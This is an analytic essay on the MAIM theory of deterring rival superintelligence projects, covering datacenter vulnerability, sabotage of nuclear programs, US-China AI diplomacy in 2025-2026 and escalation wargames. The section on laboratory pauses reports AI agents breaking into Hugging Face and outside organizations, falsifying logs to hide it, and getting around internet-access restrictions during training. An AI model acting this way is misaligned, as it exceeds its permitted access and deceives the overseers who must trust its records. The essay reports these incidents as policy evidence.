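These strikes are strong evidence that an attacker can put an ordinary datacenter out of action for more than half a year. Iran did it with drones, against one of the world's richest companies. But most customers resumed their work long before the buildings came back online. Haranas also quotes AWS as saying that most had restarted their operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

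An AI developer would find it harder to move than a bank would. A bank can rent ordinary servers in another country, but a large training run needs an enormous number of specialized chips that are close together or joined by very fast connections. Justin Copie, the chief executive of a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce computing capacity is. This scarcity helps the attacker, unless the state behind the project can take chips from someone else.

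### What survives an attack

The parts of an AI project differ greatly in how well they survive.

| Part of the project | What an attack can do | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and cooling | Destroy or disable them | Repairs that may take months or years |
| Chips | Destroy those at the site | New chips, or chips from other datacenters |
| A training run | Interrupt or corrupt it | A sound backup and enough chips to continue |
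| Trained weights | Delete or alter the copies it reaches | One intact copy |
| Research methods | Very little | Staff or records that preserve them |
| Staff | Kill some or frighten them away | Time to hire and train others |

A saboteur can therefore attack the equipment much more easily than the knowledge. Delaney lists frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers among the actions China might consider, but these would leave the researchers' published and recorded work intact. The weights are even harder to eliminate because the attacker has to find every copy.

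A copy of the weights is of little use without chips, though, so destroying equipment can still cause a serious delay. The length depends on how much work continues in the meantime. If full computing power takes *T* months to restore and research runs at a share *s* of its normal pace until then, the delay is

*T* × (1 − *s*).

An attack that does severe visible damage might delay a project much less than the damage suggests. Suppose an attack destroys most of a developer's chips, and replacing them takes a year. If researchers keep up half their normal pace by using the remaining chips and improving their algorithms, the delay is six months. If the government finds replacement chips within two months, the delay is only one month.

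Attacking the supply of new chips would lengthen *T*. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a powerful state could cut off access to the best AI hardware for months or years, because the hardware's supply chains are easy to disrupt. A blockade would do little about chips the developer already had, so it would work best alongside an attack on datacenters. The blockade would also hurt many countries that had no part in the dispute.

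Delay might be enough to prevent a monopoly. If China is six months behind the United States and keeps working, a six-month delay to American AI lets China catch up. Neither country would then have sole control of superintelligence, though both may soon build it. The delay does much less to reduce the danger that a developer loses control of its AI. Unless governments use the time to make AI safer, two countries may end up taking that risk instead of one.

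Only the most extreme attacks could set back a whole country's AI development by years. Delaney describes a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics over a huge area, but this would be a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed country.

### What happened to sabotaged nuclear programs

States have attacked nuclear programs often enough to provide some evidence of what sabotage achieves.

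| Attack | What it destroyed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian commandos at the Vemork plant, 1943 | About 500 kilograms of heavy water, which Germany wanted for reactor research, and the equipment that made it | Production resumed within months, and the Allies attacked twice more |
| Israeli air strike on Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | The reactor | Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium but had no bomb by the 1991 Gulf War |
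| Israeli air strike on al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | A nearly finished reactor | Syria is not known to have rebuilt it |
| Stuxnet at Natanz, Iran, about 2009–2010 | Probably about 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Much of Iran's known enrichment capacity | Estimates of the delay ranged from months to about two years |

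Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the closest precedent for covert sabotage of an AI project. The plant enriched uranium in centrifuges, which spin very fast. Stuxnet took over the equipment that controlled their speed, made them spin too fast and then too slowly, and hid the changes from the operators. David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security compared the worm's code with international inspectors' records. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), they concluded that it had probably destroyed about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 centrifuges Iran had installed.

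Estimates of the delay vary widely. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration put it at 18 months to two years, though other experts were more skeptical. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), the researcher Ivanka Barzashka examined the inspectors' data, found the evidence of serious damage inconclusive, and argued that the attack might even have helped Iran. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout. The officials had secret intelligence, but they also had a reason to present the operation as a success. Barzashka's data were better documented but could not show how fast Iran would have expanded without the worm.

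The attack on Osirak destroyed the reactor, and France, which had supplied it, never rebuilt it. The dispute is over whether the attack made the danger worse. Supporters of the strike argue that Iraq lost its easiest route to plutonium and still had no bomb ten years later. But in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources and interviews with scientists, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that Iraq had no dedicated weapons program before the attack and started one because of it. She also considered the reactor poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs.

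Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the program grew from 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000 after the strike. His testimony is not very reliable on its own, because he exaggerated other claims about Iraqi weapons. Braut-Hegghammer's stronger evidence suggests the strike delayed one route to a bomb but made Iraq more determined to find another.

Comparative studies give sabotage modest support at best. Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osirak* (2005), doubted that even the best-known strike, on Osirak, had delayed the targeted program much. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared wartime and peacetime attacks on nuclear facilities and found that bombing had delayed some programs, but in circumstances that would be hard to repeat. The cases are few, and nobody can observe how quickly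 each country would have progressed without interference.

Estimates of how long the June 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program varied greatly depending on what they measured. American bombers dropped 14 of the largest conventional bombs in the US arsenal on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. In an early, low-confidence assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a delay of only a few months. The CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could restart some enrichment within months.

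These estimates are partly compatible, since starting a few centrifuges takes much less time than rebuilding a whole industry. They leave out the uranium Iran had already enriched. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors could not confirm afterwards where all of it was.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

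As with these programs, skilled people can rebuild AI equipment if they still have the money and the will. A government planning to sabotage an AI project should therefore expect to need several attacks, as the Allies did at Vemork. A target that depends on outside suppliers recovers more slowly. France refused to rebuild Iraq's Osirak reactor, and an AI project would similarly depend on the few companies that can make advanced AI chips.

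A large AI datacenter is easier to attack than a uranium enrichment plant because it takes up more space and uses more power. Iran could put its Fordow plant inside a mountain because centrifuges need relatively little of either. Iran could also store enriched uranium without keeping the plant running, whereas an AI runs only while its chips have power. An attacker can therefore stop the AI by cutting the power, at least until the developer moves a copy to another site.

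Copying helps the defender much more in AI than it did in Iran's nuclear program. An AI developer can copy its model weights and send them abroad over a network before an attack begins, which Iran could not do with its uranium. American and Chinese developers also work in countries with many datacenters that could take over part of the project, while Iran had no large commercial industry with replacement centrifuges.

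How much a delay achieves also depends on how fast the work is moving. Delaying a slow nuclear program by two years may give diplomats time to negotiate. In an intelligence recursion, even a six-month stoppage could hold back progress that would ordinarily take years. But a developer that still had its weights and methods could resume at the same pace once it found enough chips, so the attacker would have to look for new datacenters as well as monitor the ones it had hit.

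## Have states behaved as the paper predicts?

In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". They call it the default, meaning it needs no treaty, because each power can already spy on and sabotage the other's projects. The behavior of the United States and China since then is a test of that claim.

The weaker version of the claim is that each side's AI projects are vulnerable to attack by the other. Iran's strikes on Amazon's datacenters support this, at least for buildings. The stronger version is that governments know about this vulnerability and hold back because of it. The paper's wording shifts between the two. The abstract presents MAIM as a fact, the executive summary says states are "already approaching" it, and a figure caption says MAIM and MAD can both describe the situation once MAIM is common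 knowledge, meaning each side knows about the threat and knows that the other does too.

Only the stronger version could keep the peace. It implies four predictions, but ordinary rivalry would produce some of the same behavior.

| Prediction | Would ordinary rivalry produce it too? | What would point to MAIM in particular |
|---|---|---|
| States spy on rival AI projects | Yes, because AI secrets are valuable | Spies look for signs of a bid for monopoly, as well as for secrets to copy |
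| States prepare attacks on them | Partly, because armed forces prepare attacks on many kinds of infrastructure | Plans aim at the training of advanced AI |
| States signal what they will not accept | Partly, because rivals warn each other about many things | A government warns that a certain kind of AI project will bring sabotage |
| States hold back from open bids for dominance | Rarely | Leaders slow down because they expect sabotage |

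### Spying and preparing attacks

The evidence for spying is good, but most of it concerns theft. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and datacenters while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. American economic espionage law covers anyone who knows that a theft will benefit a foreign government, whether or not that government ordered it. The files would have helped someone build a datacenter like Google's, and that reason for stealing them is unrelated to MAIM.

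Other cases remain unproven. In late 2026 the New York Times reported that US security services suspected a businesswoman close to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe the relationship had compromised national security or company secrets, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

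There is also public evidence of preparation for attacks, though not on AI. In February 2024, US agencies warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had gained access to American energy, water and transport networks in order to disrupt them in a crisis. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans present took this as a warning about Taiwan. The intrusions appear to have been preparation for a war over Taiwan, but hackers who can shut down a power grid can also shut down a datacenter that depends on it, so China may have some of the means that MAIM requires.

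### Has a state attacked a training project?

Two known attacks resemble the sabotage the paper predicts, but neither is a confirmed state attack on a frontier training project. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek limited new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks on its services. Chinese state media, citing a security company, said the attacks came from internet addresses in the United States. But hackers of any nationality can use an American address, and the attacks disrupted a public service rather than the training of a model. In the other case, Iran's drones hit ordinary cloud datacenters during a war.

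The absence of public reports is weak evidence that no covert sabotage has occurred. For the public to learn of sabotage, the developer has to notice the damage and trace it to a foreign state, and someone then has to disclose it. If developers noticed half of all sabotage and traced half of what they noticed, and 40 percent of the traced cases became public, the public would learn of only 10 percent of all sabotage. Someone who initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that a state had sabotaged a particular project should then still put it at about 18 percent after hearing no reports.

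The saboteur and the victim both have reasons to keep quiet about an attack. An attacker that boasted would invite retaliation and reveal its methods, while a developer that admitted to a corrupted training run might alarm its investors and customers.

The absence of reported attacks is much better evidence about the upper rungs of the escalation ladder than about the lower ones, because neither Washington nor Beijing could hide a missile strike on a large datacenter in the other's country. No such strike has happened. This fits the hope expressed in "Superintelligence Strategy" that kinetic attacks will be unnecessary, but it also fits a world in which neither government has seriously considered sabotaging the other's AI.

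### Have the two powers held back?

The US government has not talked as if it expected sabotage. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison for the kind of project they expect China to attack, although the Genesis Mission is not an attempt to build superintelligence.

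Trump repeated the message in 2026. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November he said, "Whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his abbreviation for "super intelligence"), but he was also open to working with China on safeguards, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

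Other American officials have tried to reassure China. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in early December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He still insisted on a favorable balance of power in Asia and the Pacific, which a government can want without wanting a monopoly. But Chinese planners have to decide whether Colby or the president better describes American aims.

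American and Chinese companies have said they want to build superintelligence. In an essay in Persuasion, the campaigner Andrea Miotti quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the company "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. OpenAI has also published a target date for building an automated AI researcher, which suggests the same goal. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, described artificial superintelligence as Alibaba's long-term goal.

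Hendrycks and colleagues could reconcile all this with MAIM by arguing that neither country has yet done anything it was supposed to prevent. Competition among several American companies is not a state's bid for sole control, and no laboratory has announced an intelligence recursion. In March 2025, Superintelligence Strategy noted that corporations were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects".

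This defense is reasonable, but it also means the deterrent is untested. A government racing toward the line because it expects no attack behaves just like one that plans to stop at the last moment. The evidence so far is therefore compatible with the weaker version of the default claim but gives little support to the stronger one.

Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, suggests that the race resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Washington sees no reason to slow down because it believes it is ahead, while Beijing fears that slowing down would mean losing. Chicken fits their public statements better than a stalemate does. But drivers in Chicken swerve when they are convinced a crash is coming, so MAIM would need to make sabotage look similarly likely.

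### What have the governments told each other?

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss the dangers of AI. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said they had held a first AI dialogue during recent trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange due by November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

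Trump says "super intelligence" when he means AI in general, because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. China calls the same talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. An official who uses Trump's term therefore may not mean superintelligence in the paper's sense.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent had said that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count it as the promised exchange. English-language news reports up to 4 December do not mention a separate session.

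After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement released afterward included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In 2024, Xi had reached a narrower understanding with President Biden that AI should never decide to launch a nuclear war. Both agreements cover military uses of AI, and neither limits how powerful an AI a country may build.

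The incident channel is more closely related to MAIM. Before the September summit, Bessent said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). Both governments therefore seem to take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, but the announced agenda doesn't include the other motive for sabotage, fear of domination by a rival.

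The agenda also lacks the warning that deterrence depends on, because a government cannot learn from an accident-reporting channel which projects its rival would sabotage. The two governments may have exchanged such threats in private, which could still deter them even though the public and the laboratories' own staff would not know.

China's public warnings have been about Taiwan and chip controls instead. Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan in Shenzhen, and Chinese ministries threatened countermeasures after the United States tightened its chip controls on 16 November to restrict Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign datacenters. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an estimate that such rentals would have provided nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent.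 If enforcement stopped both, China would lose well over a third of its expected computing power without any sabotage.

China chose not to retaliate immediately. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment. A researcher at the commerce ministry said China still had "many options". Cutting off minerals would be on the top rung of the paper's escalation ladder, as a threat to a rival's non-AI assets. But China would be doing it to get more chips, not to stop an American superintelligence project.

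### Chinese views

Chinese officials describe the danger of AI differently from Hendrycks and colleagues. In Shenzhen, Xi called on China and the United States to guard against safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside talks between Washington and Beijing, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

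Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in November that new technologies such as AI could escalate conflicts. He also warned against stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers, according to Sada El-Balad's *الصين*. A government with this position would find it awkward to endorse MAIM in public, since MAIM treats a foreign company's datacenter as a possible threat to national survival. Its intelligence agencies might still act on the theory, as Volt Typhoon shows that a state's secret preparations can go far beyond what its diplomats say.

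Some Chinese scholars doubt American motives. Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage AI risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage. The hope in the paper is that states will move from deterrence to inspections, but Chinese leaders would have less reason to let inspectors into their datacenters if they thought safety cooperation would lock in an American lead.

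These remarks concern American policy and AI governance and do not mention MAIM, so they are indirect evidence of how Beijing would receive the theory. They suggest that China would object more to the idea that each state may decide for itself when to attack than to the claim that uncontrolled AI is dangerous.

### Why did the laboratories pause?

The clearest examples of restraint in 2026 came from companies. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In August, OpenAI announced it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It paused more work in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training.

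In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during faulty tests. By the end of August it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses followed failures in the companies' own safeguards, and there is no public sign that fear of foreign sabotage caused them, though they could look like MAIM at work because two leading American developers slowed down while racing toward more powerful AI. The conditions for resuming work also fit the safety explanation. OpenAI said in September that it would restart training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Better safeguards would do little to reassure a foreign government that feared American domination, so a company that had paused to avoid sabotage would have needed to offer something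 else.

MAIM also predicts restraint by states, but the US government did not order these pauses. Trump rejected slowing down in the same month that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models.

A rival has less reason to sabotage a laboratory that pauses when its AI misbehaves, because that laboratory is less likely to lose control. Companies that pause may therefore reduce one motive for sabotage without anyone threatening them. The effect would be stronger if foreign governments could check that a pause was real.

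### When an accident looks like an attack

The same incidents show how easily a government could mistake an accident for sabotage. Hugging Face did not know who had broken into its systems until OpenAI disclosed days later that OpenAI's models were responsible. In NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, Robert Wright quotes Stella Biderman, head of an AI research nonprofit: "If this was a Chinese model, it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare."

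The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that Hugging Face analyzed the attack with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, because safeguards on the American models it tried first had blocked the work. The model that carried out the attack was American. A model's nationality is therefore poor evidence of which government, if any, is behind an intrusion.

OpenAI said that one of its models also got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. As a close American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack. If the same model had entered a Chinese ministry's website, Beijing might have found it hard to believe that the US government was not involved.

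Wright imagines a more dangerous case. A non-state group uses AI to take down part of the American power grid, a president blames China, and the two countries retaliate against each other until they are at war. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* replied that the United States was unlikely to wrongly blame China, and that retaliation for cyberattacks has generally been limited. Wright answers that this assumes capable intelligence agencies and a president who listens to them. The record of limited retaliation is the best evidence available, but it comes from a time when governments did not expect rivals to sabotage their AI.

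By making governments expect sabotage, MAIM would also make them more likely to see it where there is none. Suppose investigators find traces in a laboratory's network that a foreign saboteur would be three times as likely to leave as a runaway agent. An official who had thought 5 percent of such intrusions were sabotage would put the chance at about 14 percent, and would probably treat the incident as an accident. An official who accepted MAIM and had started at 30 percent would put it at about 56 percent.

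A state could also mistake sabotage for an accident. AI agents are now known to break into outside systems by accident, so a rival could sabotage a laboratory and let its target blame a runaway agent. This would reduce the risk of retaliation but, like other covert sabotage, would not serve as a warning.

The new incident channel could help most with accidental intrusions, since a prompt explanation from Washington might stop Beijing from retaliating. But a government can only explain an incident it knows about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. During the Hugging Face break-in, the US government could not have given China a reliable explanation until OpenAI had worked out that its agents were responsible.

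## What happens when sabotage fails?

As far as the public knows, no government has tried to sabotage a rival's most advanced AI project, so nobody has seen how the two sides would act after a failed attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the attacker to consider stronger measures, but much would depend on whether the target noticed the attack and how it responded.

Suppose Chinese hackers tamper with the software an American laboratory uses to train its models, but training continues at almost its usual pace. The table shows four things that could happen next.

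| What happens next | What China knows | What the United States knows | What China wants | What the United States wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the attack | Its code went in, but it may not know the effect | Nothing, or that a training run went slightly wrong | To find out whether the attack worked and keep its access | To finish the model |
| The laboratory finds the code, then hardens, disperses or hides its work | It has lost its access and can see less than before | Someone got in, and perhaps who | To find another route before the project advances too far | To keep the next attacker out |
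| The United States retaliates | Washington blames it and is willing to act | It has a suspect, and perhaps proof | To avoid looking weak without starting a war | To make another attack look too costly |
| China moves to a more severe attack | Milder measures did not stop the project | China may not stop at one attempt | To stop the project while it still can | To protect the project or find a settlement |

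One of these outcomes can also lead to another, and a crisis might pass through all four within months.

### If nobody notices the attack

An unnoticed attack carries little immediate risk of war, because the Americans have nothing to respond to. But the Chinese hackers may not be able to tell whether their code did any harm until the laboratory finishes and tests the model, which could take months. Meanwhile, Chinese leaders might believe they had delayed the project, or mistake an ordinary bug for the result of their attack.

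Hackers lose so little when sabotage fails that they have good reason to try again. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller points out that a low chance of success will not deter an attacker who would lose little by trying, and that this would be true of some attacks on AI. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection on how competition over AI could lead to conflict. RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers.

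A saboteur who keeps trying after failed attacks can't count on staying hidden. Suppose each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of working and a 10 percent chance of being exposed. Over ten attempts, the hackers would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and the laboratory would have the same chance of catching them at least once.

### If the laboratory finds it

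Once the laboratory's engineers found the code, they would close the route the hackers had used, check their backups for damage and restrict access to the training software. China could lose a source of intelligence as well as a weapon, because hackers who can change a laboratory's files can usually read them too. The break-in may have been China's best way of learning how close the laboratory was to an intelligence recursion. Chinese leaders could then be just as frightened as before and know less about the laboratory's progress.

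How much the American response alarmed China would depend on its form. China would see less of the project if the laboratory hid its work. Spreading the work over more datacenters might leave the project visible but would make it harder to stop. Mueller thinks many measures like dispersal pose little or no threat to other countries, because they add little to a state's power to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence" would lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation.

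This disagreement is partly about what a rival fears. Spare datacenters would not make an attack by American armed forces more likely, so they need not alarm China if that is what it fears. But MAIM assumes that rivals fear the finished superintelligence. Anything that kept the project running would then be a threat, so even purely defensive measures could alarm them.

The United States would also struggle to leave its projects vulnerable on purpose after such an attack. Mueller observes that a state cannot maximize both the protection that discourages attacks and the vulnerability that reassures rivals. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and a company that had just found foreign code in its training software would probably fix the problem whatever Washington had promised Beijing. Some gaps would remain, though, and protecting only some targets may achieve little because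 a saboteur can choose among chips, power supplies, software and staff.

### If the target retaliates

A failed attack does little damage, which favors a mild response, but it also shows that the attacker is willing to try, which favors a response harsh enough to prevent another attempt. According to Mueller, damaging the attacker's own AI industry in return might not be enough, because a state that was losing the race might accept that damage in exchange for harming the leader's more valuable industry. To deter it, the leading state would have to threaten greater harm, even though the original attack had achieved almost nothing.

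Mueller expects nuclear and conventional forces to discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry. Smaller or more ambiguous attacks would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, but neither side can be sure in advance where the threshold for such a response lies. A cautious saboteur would therefore stay well below it.

The US government would first have to decide who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, acted as American policymakers. In the scenario, China exploited public anger about AI and job losses, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The players struggled to identify the culprit and agree on a response in time, because they found it hard to tell domestic protest from foreign influence, hacking and physical attack.

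RAND wrote the Chinese attacks into the scenario, so these games are evidence about how Americans might respond, not about what China would do. A slow response could leave time for diplomacy, but it could also convince the attacker that it had escaped blame and could safely try again.

Even sabotage that works can fail to make the target back down. Delaney's estimates, described earlier, imply a 17 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would substantially delay American AI but the United States would not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). In that case, China would have gained some time but would also be confronting a nuclear power.

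### What are the "sober next steps"?

Hendrycks and Khoja think states could "justifiably consider sober next steps" against a rival that kept going despite milder attacks, but they do not say what those steps are. Judging by the escalation ladder, they may mean missile strikes or broader hostilities, but the phrase could also cover a blockade or a last attempt at negotiation.

Superintelligence Strategy also leaves open how many times a state should try milder measures, how long it should wait between them, and whether anyone besides the attacker should judge the evidence. The word "justifiably" needs explanation too. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. A state whose sabotage had failed might therefore have to show that the danger was imminent, which would be difficult if it could not see what its rival's chips were computing.

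Vagueness can strengthen a threat or a red line, but the rival's leaders might also interpret a vague threat in the mildest way, especially if earlier attacks had done them little harm.

Continuing work after an attack may also be weaker evidence of hostile intentions than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. A laboratory that had not noticed earlier attacks would appear to be ignoring them, and one that had noticed them would probably improve its security whether or not it was building superintelligence.

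Suppose China thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an American project is a bid for monopoly. It also thinks that 95 percent of real bids would harden their defenses after an attack, but so would 70 percent of innocent projects. Seeing the project harden its defenses should then raise China's estimate only to about 37 percent. If 95 percent of real bids but only 20 percent of innocent projects would refuse an inspection, a refusal would raise the original estimate to about 67 percent. China would therefore learn much more by asking for an inspection than by watching how the laboratory reacted to sabotage, though even after a refusal there would be a one-in-three chance that the project was innocent.

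### If only missiles are left

Escalation would be especially dangerous if the milder forms of sabotage stopped working. In *Against racing to AGI* (July 2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security at leading AI projects to improve as the stakes rise. Developers could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in their software, which might protect them even against skilled government hackers. Better surveillance could also make it harder for insiders to tamper with a project. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks both became ineffective, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes.

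Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this "a dangerously unstable situation". They imagine a state that has started to hide its most advanced work. Its rival wrongly concludes that the work is happening in a particular datacenter. With no milder way to stop it, the rival considers a missile strike, which could lead to nuclear war.

Sabotage could fail even if some cyberattacks still worked. A state might lack the hackers it needs, or its cyberattacks might do too little damage to the project that worried it most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have had severe effects, even in wars involving countries with leading cyber capabilities. This evidence is relevant but limited, because an army that is already dropping bombs has less need for cyberattacks than a government trying to avoid a war.

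Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, think kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary. Both views could be right at different times. Government hackers had good prospects when laboratories' security was as lax as Hendrycks and Khoja described in 2025, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are concerned with projects that may be much better protected. Failed sabotage could speed up this improvement in security, since each attack a laboratory discovers gives it a reason to close another route. A government that relied on cyberattacks for too long could therefore make them less useful.

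Missiles might be unnecessary either because cyberattacks stopped the project first or because the racing state gave up for fear of a missile strike. In the second case, deterrence would still depend on being ready to fire missiles, and that readiness carries the risk of a mistake.

Even the threat of missiles might eventually stop deterring states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and distributed training to eventually make very large datacenters unnecessary, which would leave missiles without an obvious target. They think escalation would eventually become quite plausible unless rival states reduced their threats to each other. But they do not conclude that states should reject deterrence, because a race without it would also increase the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot determine which risk is greater.

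### Why the rungs are not separate safeguards

The steps on the escalation ladder do not have independent chances of stopping a project. Suppose, using invented numbers, that covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, kinetic attacks and broader hostilities each have a 60 percent chance of success. If those chances were independent, all four would fail in only about 2.6 percent of cases (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

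But a state cannot use any step of the ladder against a project it has not detected. If it detects only 70 percent of projects in time, the whole ladder fails in about 32 percent of cases, made up of the 30 percent it misses and the roughly 2 percent it detects but cannot stop. The next table shows how the result changes if one of these assumptions changes.

| Assumption | How often the ladder fails |
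|---|---|
| Detection works 70% of the time and each of four attacks works 60% of the time | 32% |
| The state adds a fifth kind of attack that works 60% of the time | 31% |
| Each of the four attacks works 90% of the time | 30% |
| Detection works 90% of the time | 12% |
| Leaders rule out kinetic attacks and broader hostilities | 41% |
| Each failure makes the next attack 15 percentage points less likely to work | 39% |

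Better attacks hardly help in this illustration, because they can't stop projects the state fails to detect. A government with these odds would gain much more from improving its intelligence or agreeing on inspections than from adding to its stock of cyberattacks. The real numbers could be very different, but the ladder can never succeed more often than the state detects a project.

Other weaknesses could affect several rungs at once. Covert sabotage and an overt cyberattack might rely on the same break-in. A spare copy of the model stored in another country could survive both a cyberattack and a missile strike. Leaders who were too afraid of war to order an overt cyberattack would probably not order a missile strike either.

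### What do games and models show about escalation?

*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game RAND developed to study when the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force against the other's AI industry to slow it down. The game is also meant to study how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks players take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND describes the results of the early games as initial observations and hypotheses. They can suggest how a crisis might develop, but they are not yet tested findings about how governments behave.

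Another game, Intelligence Rising, lets teams play governments and AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. This supports the idea that a state might turn to force when it sees no other way to catch up, but "sometimes" is too vague to show how likely that is.

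Crisis simulations run in early 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, were less alarming. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. CSIS was largely testing arguments about AI that helps armed forces plan and fight. Players might behave differently if they believed that a rival's AI could soon make their nuclear weapons useless.

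Games are useful for discovering which options people consider and where they misunderstand each other, but much less useful for estimating how often real governments would go to war. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense and strategy publication, distinguishes games that explore a new problem from those that people play many times to support wider inferences. Most of the analytic games it reviewed had too few controls and did not adequately measure statistical significance.

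Suppose three of ten games ended in a military attack. Even if the players behaved exactly like real leaders, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The players also know that nobody will die if they make a mistake. And if the rules determine whether a cyberattack succeeds, the game cannot show how well cyberattacks would work against a real datacenter.

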